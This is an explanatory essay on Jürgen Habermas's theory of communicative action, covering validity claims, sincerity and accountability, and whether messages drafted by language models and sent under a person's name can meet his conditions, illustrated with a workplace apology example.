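# Habermas's Conditions for Rational Communication and Machine-Generated Text

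## Habermas's theory and the messages people now send with AI

Jürgen Habermas (18 June 1929 – 14 March 2026) was a German philosopher and social theorist. His main work, the two-volume *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), is an account of how people act together by talking and what they have to assume about each other to do so. In his account, they assume, among other things, that the other person means what they say and will answer for it. Habermas was thinking of conversation between people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write a good deal of what people read, including messages sent under a friend's or colleague's name, and it is an open question whether such text can meet his conditions.

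Habermas grew up in Gummersbach and had repeated operations for a cleft palate as a child. Moulson (2026), in *Influential German philosopher Jürgen Habermas dies at 96*, links the experience to his later thinking about language. Habermas remembered struggling to make himself understood, and remarked that "the written form conceals the flaws of the oral." He was fifteen when Nazi Germany fell, and learning of its crimes afterwards turned him towards philosophy. In 1953, at twenty-four, he published a newspaper attack on Martin Heidegger, one of the best-known German philosophers of the time, for reissuing lectures from 1935 that praised the Nazi movement. He became assistant to Theodor Adorno at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, home of the Frankfurt School, a circle of Marxist-influenced critics of modern society. Its senior figure, Max Horkheimer, thought him too radical,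 and Habermas finished his second thesis in Marburg instead. From 1971 to 1981 he directed a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, where he did the research for his main book, and he then taught in Frankfurt until 1994. He wrote for newspapers almost until his death, and Pensky (2026), in the review *Jürgen Habermas*, dates his last public essay to November 2025.

### Coordination without force or payment

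Any society needs its members to coordinate their actions. Payment and punishment can achieve this without persuasion, as when employers pay people to turn up or the state fines drivers who ignore a red light. Habermas wanted to know how people coordinate through speech without threats or payment, as they evidently do every day in families, in committees and among friends.

The social theory Habermas inherited gave him little help. Max Weber, a founder of German sociology, started from a lone actor who has a goal and chooses the means to reach it. This actor treats other people as conditions to reckon with, and talk as one more way to influence them. Horkheimer and Adorno were more pessimistic and came to see the spread of reason in modern life as the spread of control. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, he replied that this conclusion follows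 only if one mistakes technical control for the whole of reason. People also exercise reason when they try to convince each other, which a lone actor cannot do.

Habermas's argument depends on what it means to agree. If one person threatens another into saying yes, the result may look like agreement from outside, but the person who gave in does not regard it as something they agreed to. For Habermas, agreement has to rest on reasons that either side could have questioned, so the hearer must have been free to say no. He therefore needed an account of what a speaker offers that a hearer can accept or reject, and he drew on speech act theory to develop one.

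### What people do with words

A speech act is an action performed by saying something, such as asserting, promising, apologising or warning. The British philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the idea and the American John Searle developed it. Both separated what a sentence means from what a speaker does with it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the remark that it is snowy in Chicago can be a warning to drive carefully, a plea to put off a trip, or the answer to a question, though it describes the same weather each time.

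Austin distinguished the illocutionary act, which a speaker performs *in* saying something, from the perlocutionary act, which is the effect the speaker brings about *by* saying it. In Habermas's example, a woman tells an acquaintance that she has given notice at work. Her illocutionary act is an assertion, and it succeeds if he understands her and accepts that it is true. If she also wanted to frighten him and did, his fright is a perlocutionary effect. Another hearer might have felt relief at the same words, because the sentence itself doesn't determine which effect it will have.

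The word "hereby" gives a rough test. "I hereby promise to come" is a promise, and "I hereby warn you" is a warning, but nobody frightens or flatters anyone by announcing that they hereby do so. Habermas took over from another British philosopher, P. F. Strawson, the point behind the test. Speakers can reach their illocutionary aims only by making them plain. With perlocutionary aims of the fright-and-flattery kind the speaker had better keep quiet, because a flatterer who declares the purpose of the compliment has wasted it. (This is where Habermas's notion of concealed strategic action comes from, meaning strategic action that works only because the hearer believes the speaker seeks understanding.)

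Unlike Austin, Habermas counts an illocutionary act as fully successful only when the hearer accepts it as well as understanding it. Acceptance then binds both parties. If a friend warns the woman against resigning, and she accepts the warning and stays in her job, her staying follows from their agreement, not from an effect he produced in her. The speaker also implicitly guarantees that there are good reasons to give if the hearer asks. Habermas calls what the speaker guarantees a validity claim, which is raised in speaking and which the hearer may reject and the speaker must be ready to back up.

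Some critics think Habermas links understanding an utterance too closely to accepting it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, one can understand a claim that an action is right without knowing how the speaker would justify it, let alone agreeing. That seems correct, but it does less to undermine the weaker claim that someone who issues a warning or makes a promise invites the question "why should I believe you?" and owes an answer. The weaker claim matters most for messages.

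### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas sorts social action by the attitude people take to each other. In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an agreement they accept for reasons. In strategic action, people influence others to get the result they want, whether or not they give good reasons.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates communicative and strategic action with the example of a snowed-in road in a rural town. In the communicative version, the neighbours talk it over, find that they all want the road open, and agree to take turns clearing it. In the strategic version, a rich recluse who cares nothing for the neighbours calls the mayor and hints at withholding a campaign donation if the road isn't cleared. The road may end up equally clear in both cases, but the neighbours could have persuaded each other to adopt a different plan, whereas the recluse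 had decided on the outcome before calling and used the mayor to get it.

Habermas sometimes draws the contrast between communicative and strategic action too sharply. In one place he says that people in communicative action pursue only illocutionary aims. But hardly anyone talks only to be understood and agreed with; the neighbours also want a clear road. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses his later wording, which allows people further goals as long as they pursue the illocutionary ones "without reservation" and achieve the rest through them. He also tends to write as though strategic actors were selfish, but several critics have pointed out that they need not be. A doctor who exaggerates a scan result to scare a patient into quitting smoking may want only what is good for the patient. The doctor is still acting strategically, because the exaggeration is meant to persuade through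 fear rather than reasons.

Strategic action is not wrong in itself. Two people haggling over a used car each want the better price, both know it, and neither objects. Habermas thought modern societies could not function without markets and public offices in which people deal with each other on these terms, since it would be exhausting to justify everything to everyone. He worried about money and power taking over parts of life that depend on people reaching an understanding, such as family life or democratic debate. He called this the colonisation of the lifeworld, which is the stock of shared assumptions and practices that people rely on when they talk.

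Private messages mostly belong to the part of life Habermas wanted to protect. An apology to a sister or a thank-you note to a teacher has a purpose, but the reader takes it as an attempt to connect with them. They would think differently of it if they learned that it was only a means to something else.

### Writing with a language model

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. It adds one of the likely candidates to the text and repeats the calculation until the passage is complete. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit an enormous body of existing writing. Further training, much of it based on people's judgments of better and worse answers, makes it more likely to give replies that users find helpful. The trained model can write anyone a fluent apology for missing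 any party.

People who write messages with AI usually begin with an instruction, a few notes or a rough draft. The model returns finished prose, which they send with or without changes. Researchers call the wider practice AI-mediated communication, meaning communication between people in which software modifies, augments or generates the messages. It ranges from a phone suggesting a three-word reply to a program composing a whole letter. From here on, an AI-drafted message means one whose wording comes wholly or largely from a language model and which a person sends as their own.

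Hundreds of millions of people use AI to draft and refine text, according to *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). This figure counts people rather than messages, so it doesn't show what share of an average inbox was written by AI.

In their main experiment, the researchers looked more closely at what people do with an AI draft. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on three political proposals each. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points, and then wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three AI models (Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT) then wrote its own paragraph based on either the rating, the bullet points or the participant's paragraph. The researchers told participants to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion.

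Participants changed the AI's text in only 23% of cases, and most of the changes were small. When asked which paragraph they would rather use to communicate their view, they chose the AI's in 63% of 4,503 cases and their own in about 16%. Saving effort cannot explain much of this preference, since they had already written their own paragraph. Roughly half of those who chose the AI's version said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written. Participants chose the AI's version more than half the time even when the model had received only a number between 0 and 100. The model supplied the reasons in those paragraphs, and people either recognised them as their own or accepted them anyway.

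It is hard to say how far this applies to private letters, because the participants were writing for researchers on topics they had not chosen. Someone writing to a grieving friend may well take more care. Still, given the low rate of editing, it is unsafe to assume that a person who sends an AI draft has reworked it.

### Who seems to be speaking

A language model can generate the words "I am so sorry about your father" for a bereaved reader in different circumstances, and Habermas's theory applies differently to each.

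The reader may have told a chatbot about the death and received the words in reply. In that case the chatbot is answering as itself, and the reader knows that a program produced the sentence, whatever comfort they take from it.

People also send AI-drafted messages under their own names. For example, when someone's father dies, a friend might ask a model to write a condolence note, then sign and send it. The recipient would wrongly believe that the friend wrote the note, but the friend is real, may have known the father, and may feel the sorrow expressed in the note.

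Software can also run every part of an account that has a name and a photograph, so that the reader thinks a person is writing. Fluency makes it easy for a machine to pose as a person in this way. Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) observe in *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds* that people may be unable to tell such systems from a human in conversation.

Some cases are hard to classify. Someone might set a program to answer all their messages and never look at the replies. These go out under their name, but no person chose the words or read them before they were sent. This could count as an extreme kind of AI drafting or as a machine posing as a real person, depending on how much a sender has to do to make a text their own.

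### What Habermas said about AI

Habermas lived to see people use generative AI to write messages, but he left no systematic treatment of the technology. In an interview with Steinmetz-Jenkins (2025), *Jürgen Habermas Still Believes in Modernity*, he mentioned artificial intelligence once, in a list of developments whose meaning philosophy should help people grasp, and he was referring to its effects on the workplace.

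Habermas's one public dispute on the subject concerned the Habermas Machine, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built on language models to help groups find common ground on divisive issues. According to the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025), they built and named it without his approval or involvement. He objected in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a German newspaper, in April 2025. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, reports that he thought the company was using his name for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name in future.

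Renn (2026) reports in the obituary *Jürgen Habermas* that Habermas insisted people cannot delegate human understanding to a machine. The remark is secondhand and was about a tool for settling disputes, so we cannot infer from it what he would have thought of AI writing in general, or of a friend who used a chatbot to find the right words.

All applications of the theory to language models therefore come from other scholars. Monti (2024), in *AI Enters Public Discourse*, uses it to assess the moral status of the models and of their exchanges with people. Martineau and colleagues apply the idea of colonisation to conversations with ChatGPT. Habermas's authority does not extend to these applications, so they have to be judged on their own arguments.

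What Habermas's theory implies for the condolence note depends on whether a language model can be a speaker in his sense, someone who raises claims and can be held to them. It also depends on whether a person who sends AI-drafted text under their own name still counts as its speaker.

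## How a speech act commits the speaker: truth, rightness and sincerity

Suppose Joan missed a budget review on Tuesday, and her colleague Peter had to face the finance director without the figures she was supposed to bring. On Wednesday she writes to him, "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review. I know it left you exposed. You'll have the figures by Friday." This ordinary message contains an apology, an assertion and what looks like a promise, which makes it a convenient test of Habermas's account.

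Each sentence is an offer that Peter can accept or reject. In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) distinguishes understanding such an offer from accepting it, and accepting it from acting on it. Peter could understand Joan's message and still plan his week as if it had never arrived. They begin to coordinate only when he accepts her offer.

### Three claims in one message

Habermas uses an example to show what a hearer accepts or rejects in a speech act. A professor asks someone in her seminar to fetch her a glass of water. He could dispute her right to ask by answering that she can't treat him like one of her employees. He could dispute her sincerity by answering that she only wants to show him up in front of the others. Or he could dispute the truth of something she assumed by pointing out that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the session ends.

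Habermas holds that a hearer can reject any speech act aimed at reaching an understanding as untrue, normatively wrong or insincere. The speaker therefore raises three validity claims at once. The truth claim is that things are as the speaker says or assumes. The rightness claim is that the speech act fits the norms that hold between speaker and hearer, and that those norms deserve respect. The sincerity claim is that the speaker has the belief, feeling or intention they express. Usually the speaker puts one claim forward and leaves the other two in the background. Statements put forward truth, confessions of feeling put forward sincerity, and orders and promises put forward rightness.

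Peter could reject each of Joan's sentences on any of the three grounds:

| Joan writes | Peter disputes the truth | Peter disputes the rightness | Peter disputes the sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review." | "You didn't miss it. They moved it to next week." | "Your manager sent you to Leeds. You don't owe me an apology." | "You're not sorry. You were glad to get out of it." |
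| "I know it left you exposed." | "It didn't. Nobody asked about the figures." | "You shouldn't have said that with the director copied in." | "You haven't given it a thought." |
| "You'll have the figures by Friday." | "You can't. The accounts don't close until Monday." | "Those figures aren't yours to release." | "You're just buying time." |

Rightness is the least obvious of the three. By apologising, Joan accepts that she ought to have been at the review and that Peter was entitled to expect her there. If her manager had sent her elsewhere that day, the apology would be misplaced even if her regret was real and the facts were correct.

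Her second sentence raises a difficulty that Habermas discusses at some length. Critics had argued that truth and sincerity are a single claim, because anyone who sincerely says something must also believe it is true. He replies with the case of a murderer's confession. The murderer may confess sincerely but be mistaken about what happened. He may also lie about what he knows and accidentally say something true. A judge with enough evidence could find the first confession untrue and the second insincere. Joan, too, may honestly believe that Peter had a dreadful afternoon when the director never raised the subject. Or she may write the sentence as a formality, without having thought about him, and happen to be right. A language model that knows nothing about the review could also produce "I know it left you exposed" and happen to be right.

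Habermas connects the claims with three "worlds". The objective world contains whatever is the case, such as Joan's absence on Tuesday. The social world contains the relationships and norms that people recognise as legitimate, such as a colleague's duty to turn up. The inner world contains a person's own beliefs, feelings and intentions, to which that person has privileged access. Joan refers to all three when she says she is sorry she missed the review, but Peter would need different evidence for each. He can check the minutes to see whether she was there, and he can argue with her about what colleagues owe each other. He cannot look up her regret, and Habermas thinks only her later conduct can make it credible.

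The threefold pattern comes from the German psychologist Karl Bühler, who held that people use language to represent things, to express themselves and to appeal to a hearer. Habermas based his list of claims on these functions, but in the 1976 essay "What Is Universal Pragmatics?", which opens *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he also included a claim to be intelligible. A speaker satisfies this claim as soon as the hearer understands the sentence, whereas the claims to truth, rightness and sincerity remain open to challenge. If Peter doesn't know which figures Joan means, he can ask her to rephrase without disagreeing with her about anything. By 1981 Habermas had taken intelligibility off the list and treated it as a condition of raising any claim. Current language models easily meet this condition, but a reader can't judge from their fluency whether the other three claims hold.

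### What the speaker guarantees

Peter will probably accept Joan's message without checking any of it. Habermas explains why this can be reasonable through the contrast between threats and reasons. In an example from 1981, a flight attendant who tells a passenger to stop smoking before landing appeals to safety regulations rather than threatening a penalty. The passenger can ask which regulation applies, or argue that it is unlawful or unjustified, and the attendant can answer. By raising a validity claim, the attendant invites the passenger to judge the instruction by the reasons for it.

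Hearers seldom ask for the reasons, because they rely on the speaker's guarantee, which Habermas also calls a warranty. In his view, the binding force of a speech act comes from this guarantee, not from the validity of what the speaker says. Joan's message can therefore bind her even if part of it turns out to be false.

Habermas asks that a speaker's guarantee be credible in the circumstances, not that the claim turn out to be right. If Joan had good grounds for saying Friday and the accounting system then broke down, she was wrong, but her assurance was not worthless. If she has never had access to the figures, Peter has a reason to reject her assurance on Wednesday, before anything has gone wrong. Consani (2025), in *Habermas on social irrationality*, makes the same distinction for beliefs. Ancient people who thought the Earth was flat made an understandable error given what they knew,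 whereas someone who insists on it today cannot justify the claim and is irrational.

The guarantee is also part of Habermas's theory of meaning, which he condenses into one sentence: "We understand a speech act when we know what makes it acceptable." He drew on the work of the British philosopher Michael Dummett. Many philosophers had held that to understand a statement is to know what would make it true. Dummett objected that people understand a great many statements whose truth they have no sure method of establishing, including statements about remote times and places. He proposed that understanding a statement means being able to recognise what would justify it. Habermas extends this proposal to promises, requests and confessions.

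To understand Joan's sentence about Friday, Peter has to know what would make it come true and what would entitle her to say it. It comes true if he has the figures in hand by the end of Friday, and a note saying they are on their way would not be enough. She would be entitled to say it if, for instance, she can get the figures and supplying them is her job. If he knew only what would make it true, he could picture the figures arriving but couldn't tell whether she was making a forecast or a promise. He can know what would make the offer acceptable and still reject it because he doesn't find her reasons good.

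### What follows from a yes or a no

Habermas pairs sample speech acts with the replies that accept them. "Yes, I shall depend on it" accepts a promise to come round tomorrow, and "Yes, I believe you do" accepts a confession of loathing. The replies differ because accepting each speech act has different consequences.

If Peter accepts that Joan's absence left him exposed, both of them have to treat that as settled, and she can't tell him a month later that the review went fine without her. If he accepts that she is sorry, he is entitled to expect behaviour that fits, and it would count against her if she skipped the next review without a word. The promise commits her most plainly, because she now owes Peter the figures by Friday and he can tell the director to expect them on Monday. If they don't arrive, Joan has let him down, which she would not have done if he had merely guessed, from seeing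 her at work on them, that she would finish by then. Peter doesn't have to write back for any of this to happen. Habermas allows the yes to be implicit, so it is enough that Peter reads the message and plans around Friday.

Suppose Peter replies instead that the accounts don't close until Monday. He is disputing the truth of something Joan assumed and giving a reason. Habermas thinks he must give one, because a hearer can reject a validity claim only by criticising it, whereas someone who defies a threat doesn't have to give a reason. Such disagreements often end quickly. If Joan explains that she can send provisional figures and Peter says that will do, they have agreed on a slightly different promise.

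When people cannot repair a disagreement in this way, Habermas sees three options. They can turn to discourse, in which they stop taking the disputed claim for granted, treat it as a hypothesis and weigh the reasons on each side. They can break off, as Peter would by dropping the subject and finding the figures elsewhere. Or one of them can switch to strategic action. Peter might forward the exchange to Joan's manager, expecting that fear of trouble will make her produce the figures whether or not she meant what she wrote. He would no longer be relying on her word, though he may well get the figures on Friday.

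Discourse is better suited to disputes about truth and rightness than to disputes about sincerity. If Peter doubts that Joan is sorry, he can doubt her further assurances in the same way.

People also avoid choosing between yes and no. Peter may think the apology hollow but reply "No problem at all!" because he shares an office with its author. In work from 1974, Habermas studied a serious form of this, mainly in families, and called it systematically distorted communication. According to the translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), family members keep up the appearance of agreement because an open conflict would threaten somebody's sense of who they are, and in the worst cases they don't notice that they are doing it. Even mild politeness like Peter's makes a friendly reply weak evidence that the recipient accepted the apology, whether a person or a machine drafted the apology.

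### Announcements and promises

So far "You'll have the figures by Friday" has counted as a promise, but a speaker could also say it just to mention her plans. Habermas discussed this ambiguity in a 1996 essay, using the sentence "I will sign the contract tomorrow in Tokyo." If the speaker is only announcing a plan, the hearer can object that the speaker is joking or that nobody could reach Tokyo in time. If the speaker is making a promise, or acting on behalf of a company, the hearer can also object that the speaker lacks the legal authority to sign.

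Habermas distinguishes weak from strong communicative action. In the weak kind, people rely only on each other's claims to truth and sincerity. The hearer needs to see that the speaker's reasons are good from the speaker's own point of view, but does not have to share them. In the strong kind, they also rely on norms that speaker and hearer both accept, and these norms limit which goals they may pursue.

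If Joan is clearing her desk before a holiday, Peter can believe in her Friday deadline without caring about the holiday. If she changes her plans, he can complain about little except not being told. But she has let Peter down, and she writes the sentence straight after an apology in which she admits a duty to him, so almost any reader would take the sentence as a promise. Like the promise, the apology belongs to the strong kind, since Habermas counts expressions of feeling among the speech acts that presuppose a shared social world.

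He drew the distinction because his earlier account fitted some ordinary utterances badly. Someone who says "Sit down" or "I'm leaving tomorrow" isn't looking for consensus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he was also answering the worry that he had confused understanding an utterance with agreeing on a norm. By drawing the distinction, he concedes the point for announcements and simple commands. But this makes the basis of his general claims about language less clear, since he derives all other uses of language from a basic one, and it is unclear whether that basic use already includes a commitment to shared norms.

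Habermas writes in the 1996 essay that even in weak communicative action, people expect each other to give up any intention to deceive, which strategic action permits. This is the most useful part of the essay for messages. If Joan insisted that she was only mentioning her plans, Peter could no longer accuse her of breaking a promise, but he could still ask whether she had meant what she said.

### Are there exactly three claims?

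Habermas's scheme may be too neat, and critics have attacked both the number of claims and their connection with meaning. Dorschel (1988), in *Is there any Normative Claim Internal to Stating Facts?*, objects that a hearer might reject an utterance because of its volume or style. If so, showing that hearers can reject speech acts as untrue, wrong or insincere doesn't show that these are the only grounds for rejection.

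Habermas had already met a similar proposal, inspired by the British philosopher Paul Grice, that speakers also claim to be relevant. He answered that relevance concerns a whole conversation and not a single speech act, that a hearer cannot say yes or no to it, and that at some social gatherings people are practically obliged to repeat themselves. He treated complaints that a report is "out of place" or a confession "embarrassing" as complaints about rightness. He could treat volume the same way, since shouting an apology across an office is inappropriate. Dorschel seems to be right on this point at least, because if every complaint that isn't about truth or sincerity goes under rightness, no example could ever reveal a fourth claim, and the number three depends on how one sorts the complaints.

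Niemi (2005), in *Habermas and validity claims*, finds three independent arguments in Habermas for the thesis that speakers claim truth, rightness and sincerity all at once. He thinks only one of them gives the thesis real support. That argument is based on what it means to reach an understanding, and it succeeds only if "understanding" includes agreement. The thesis is therefore safest where people want agreement, as they generally do when they apologise.

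Some complaints about style are doubts about sincerity. If Peter says that Joan's note reads like a form letter, he probably suspects that she gave him no thought.

Another objection concerns the theory of meaning. Heath (1998), in *What is a Validity Claim?*, points out that Habermas never precisely defined "validity claim", his central term. Habermas said that truth is a validity claim and that rightness and sincerity are analogous to it. For the analogy to hold, Heath argues, valid reasoning would have to preserve rightness and sincerity as it preserves truth from premises to conclusion, and each would have to be central to explaining what some class of speech acts means. But words have largely the same meaning wherever people use them. "Friday" means the same in a promise as in a weather forecast. Heath thinks this stability requires a single logic for all speech acts, and so a single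 validity claim.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further argument of Heath's, about how sentences are built. People can understand a new sentence because they know its words and the rules for combining them. Dummett's theory is attractive partly because it can explain this for assertions. But the force of an utterance, which makes it a promise or a warning, isn't built up from parts in this way, so Habermas cannot simply extend the explanation to it. Heath infers that only the claim to truth belongs to the meaning of what people say. Habermas later called rightness merely analogous to truth but didn't explain the basis of the analogy, so the objection still looks strong. The American philosopher Robert Brandom has since built a theory of meaning on the practice of giving and asking for reasons, much as Habermas wanted, with assertion as the only basic kind of speech act.

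If Heath is right, Peter can understand "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review" without taking any view on whether somebody is sorry, as he could in a phrasebook. Habermas would then be unable to argue directly from the fact that a sentence makes sense to the conclusion that somebody has vouched for its sincerity. That argument would have worked poorly for machine-generated text anyway, since programs now produce intelligible apologies on behalf of nobody in particular.

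Whatever theory of meaning is correct, however, Peter is entitled to ask Joan whether she means her apology, because she made it to him under norms they both know. The same holds for her promise. Whether or not rightness is part of what the word "Friday" contributes to a sentence, she has told a colleague he can count on her, and he can ask her to explain herself if he finds on Friday evening that he couldn't. If a program wrote the message, Peter can still ask whether it is true, appropriate and sincere, and he will ask Joan, because she sent it.

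## What sincerity and accountability require of a speaker

When Joan writes to Peter, "I'm sorry I missed Tuesday's review", she claims to feel the regret the sentence expresses. She doesn't claim to have told him everything about Tuesday, or to be right about what happened. Sylvie Loriaux, in her introduction to *Sincerity in Politics and International Relations* (2017), holds that nobody has a duty to say everything they think, but that people ought to believe what they say when they say it. Sincerity therefore doesn't require candour. If Joan missed the review for an interview for another job, she can keep that to herself and still be sincerely sorry.

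She can also be insincere while saying only true things. Suppose her train ran twenty minutes late on Tuesday, but she had never planned to attend. If she writes "My train was late", she uses a fact to make Peter believe something she knows is false. Loriaux classes deliberate exaggeration and concealment with lying when the speaker uses them to gain control over what others believe or do, but is more tolerant of jokes and white lies, which usually deceive nobody.

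A sincere speaker can be wrong about the facts, break a promise or misjudge her own feelings. Joan may promise on Wednesday to send the figures, fully intending to, and change her mind on Thursday. She then breaks her promise, but she made it sincerely. Barbara Fultner, in her translator's introduction to Habermas (2001), mentions a spouse who deceives herself about her feelings for her partner. When she says "I love you", she isn't trying to mislead him, so she is sincere if sincerity means only not deceiving him, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy glosses it. But if she is claiming to *have* the feeling, her claim fails even though she believes it. Habermas leans towards this stricter reading. In "What Is Universal Pragmatics?", he requires people who disclose an intention to show afterwards that it actually guides them.

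### Searle's condition and Habermas's claim

Searle had already made sincerity part of speech act theory. His rules for a promise require, roughly, that the hearer wants the thing done, that the speaker intends to do it (the sincerity condition), and that the utterance counts as taking on an obligation to do it. A speaker who breaks the sincerity condition has still promised, so Joan owes Peter the figures even if she never meant to send them. Searle explains this by saying that people who promise take responsibility for having the intention, whether or not they have it. "I promise you the figures by Friday, but I don't intend to send them" sounds odd because the speaker both accepts and refuses that responsibility.

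Habermas adopts the sincerity condition and thinks it must always hold when people seek an understanding. But he complains that earlier theorists of speech acts never made clear what a speaker commits to, or why a hearer should rely on it. He points out that people can't establish a commitment the way they establish other circumstances. Peter can find out whether the accounts close on Monday by looking or asking, but he can only test whether Joan has really committed herself to Friday. Until then, he has at best some signs that her offer would pass the test.

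Habermas turns Searle's sincerity condition, which can hold or fail without anyone noticing, into a claim that the hearer can accept or reject.

### Proof by conduct

Habermas attaches a different obligation to each of the three validity claims. The speaker can meet each obligation with a quick answer, or through a longer process if the hearer still has doubts.

| Claim | What Joan owes | Her first answer | If Peter still doubts it |
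|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Grounds | She points to the experience behind her certainty: "I checked the ledger this morning." | They argue about the evidence. |
| Rightness | Justification | She points to the norm she relied on: "Finance asked me to release the figures." | They argue about whether the norm deserves respect. |
| Sincerity | Proof that she is trustworthy | She gives her assurance: "I really am sorry." | He compares what she does with what she said. |

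Habermas calls Joan's obligation to show her sincerity a *Bewährungsverpflichtung*, an obligation to prove oneself. *Bewährung* is also the word German courts use for probation. Joan can't meet this obligation by arguing, since a hearer who doubts her regret will doubt her further assurances too. Argument can still help a little. The hearer might say, "You had the figures on Monday and sat on them", and she might have an explanation. They would then be arguing about what her conduct shows, which is all they have to argue about.

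Conduct is imperfect evidence of sincerity, though. If the figures arrive on Friday, Joan may have meant her promise, or she may have feared that Peter would complain to her manager. If they don't arrive, she may have lied on Wednesday, changed her mind on Thursday or found the server down on Friday. Peter can often learn more from how she handles the failure, since someone who meant the promise would warn him as soon as she knew she couldn't keep it.

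An apology is harder to test than a promise because the speaker doesn't commit to doing a particular thing by a particular date. Attending the next review, or telling the director that the gap on Tuesday was her fault, would be consistent with Joan's regret, but a prudent colleague who felt no regret might do both. Habermas describes checking truthfulness, his other word for sincerity, against the consistency of a person's later behaviour. Consistency comes in degrees, so Peter's doubt may shrink over several months until it no longer matters, even though no single act removed it.

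Peter may not care much what Joan was thinking when she made the promise, provided he gets the figures, but when she apologizes he wants her to feel regret. Sincerity therefore matters most to him in the apology, where he is least able to test it.

### Trusting first

Peter has to decide on Wednesday whether to believe Joan, but the evidence won't come until Friday or later. He has to trust her first, accepting what she says without checking it and assuming that she is sincere and will answer for it. A bank lending to a new customer is in much the same position. It can look into the customer's past, but it will only learn from the repayments whether the loan was wise.

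Habermas thinks a hearer can have good reason to give this credit. He separates speech acts that depend on an institution from those that don't. When a registrar marries a couple, the office gives the words their force, regardless of how the registrar feels. Joan's apology has no such office behind it. According to Habermas, she can still move Peter to rely on her commitment, because by making it she also raises claims that he could test.

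This explanation works well for truth and rightness, since Peter could start testing those claims the same afternoon. It works less well for sincerity, which he can test only later. Until then, he can go only by Joan's record and what he knows of her. A sceptic might say that he is counting on her fear of a bad reputation, which is a prediction about her, not trust. Prediction and trust probably both play a part in most offices. Peter may well use her record to decide whether to trust her, but he then relies on her word.

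### What speakers would lose without truthfulness

People usually condemn lying for one of two reasons. According to Loriaux, consequentialists object to the harm that lies do, including the damage to society if lying becomes common, and so they permit a lie that saves lives. Deontologists hold that lying is wrong in itself. Immanuel Kant held that even if a murderer comes to your door and asks whether your friend, whom he is pursuing, is inside, you must tell the truth if you can't avoid answering, whatever the harm.

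In *Justification and Application*, a volume of writings on ethics that appeared in English in 1993, Habermas gives another kind of reason for truthfulness. He holds that it does more than avoid deception, because the relation between speakers would collapse without it. People can avoid deceiving each other by not talking, but when they talk to reach an understanding, each has to contribute words that the other can take as an expression of what the speaker thinks.

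Suppose Peter assumed that nothing Joan says is connected to what she thinks, feels or intends. He could still learn things from her messages, for instance that she is probably about to ask for a favour. But he couldn't accept an apology from her or rely on a promise, and she couldn't repair the situation by explaining herself, because he would treat the explanation the same way. They would watch and try to influence each other, much like two poker players. This fits a passage from elsewhere in Habermas, quoted in *The Trouble with Being Earnest* (Markovits, 2006), in which he bases everyday agreement on shared knowledge, shared norms and mutual trust, all at once.

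Friends and colleagues often lie to each other and stay on good terms, but a lie succeeds only because the hearer assumes that the speaker is truthful. "Collapse" is therefore too strong as a prediction of what happens to people who lie, and more plausible as a description of what would happen if people gave up that assumption. An undetected lie also changes the relation on one side, since the liar knows that the hearer is relying on truthfulness that isn't there.

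Habermas's argument doesn't obviously commit him to Kant's view that the householder must not lie to the murderer. The two aren't trying to reach an understanding, so there is no relation of that kind between them that a lie could damage.

In his legal philosophy, as Loriaux explains, Kant leaves people free to tell others what they like, sincerely or not, because hearers decide for themselves whether to believe it. He makes an exception for lies that take away what rightfully belongs to someone else, as in fraud. Habermas also leaves hearers free to reject what they are told. But a speaker who has invited a hearer to rely on her can't excuse a false apology by saying that nobody forced the hearer to believe it.

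### What it means to answer for one's words

Habermas's word for accountability is *Zurechnungsfähigkeit*, from the verb *zurechnen*, to put something down to someone's account. In everyday German, someone who isn't *zurechnungsfähig* is not in their right mind, and lawyers long used the noun for a person's capacity to bear criminal guilt. In the interview *Kommunikative Vernunft* (Krüger, Demmerling and Habermas, 2016), Habermas separately lists three things people suppose when they talk to reach an understanding: that they hold each other accountable, that they mean what they say, and that each must, if necessary, defend their claims with reasons.

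Fultner explains accountability as a general presumption of rationality, in which speakers assume that others are able and ready to justify what they say and do. Monti quotes a later passage in which Habermas says that people become accountable by growing into a language and joining in the exchange of reasons, until they are able "to account for themselves toward others." In daily life, people presume that others are accountable without checking. Peter, for example, doesn't check that Joan was well when she wrote to him. If he found out that she had written with a high fever, he would probably stop asking about the accounts and ask how she was feeling.

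Habermas mostly writes about the capacity to give reasons, but a hearer who wants to hold a speaker to their word must also know who the speaker is and be able to find them again. In face-to-face conversation, the hearer can see who is speaking and will often meet them again. These three parts of accountability are easier to distinguish in writing, where the reader may not know who the writer is or how to reach them.

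To be accountable, a speaker must be identifiable, at least well enough for the hearer to go back to them about a claim. This doesn't always require a legal name. Someone who has posted on a forum for ten years under the same pseudonym, and has answered when challenged, is identifiable enough for its other members. An anonymous pamphleteer isn't, because readers can weigh the pamphlet's arguments but can't question its author.

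The speaker must also be able to give reasons for what she says. If an intern sends Peter the timetable under her own name, he knows whom to ask. But if she can't say why Friday is realistic, he learns only that somebody told her so.

Finally, the speaker must honor the commitments that come with what they said. Habermas's examples include more than promises. People who ask a question should treat it as settled once they have a satisfactory answer, people who assert something should drop it if it proves false, and people who give advice should follow it when they are in the same situation. A consultant whose contract ends on Thursday may be able to explain the Friday deadline fully but not to meet it. A new manager may have to keep her predecessor's promise without knowing why he made it.

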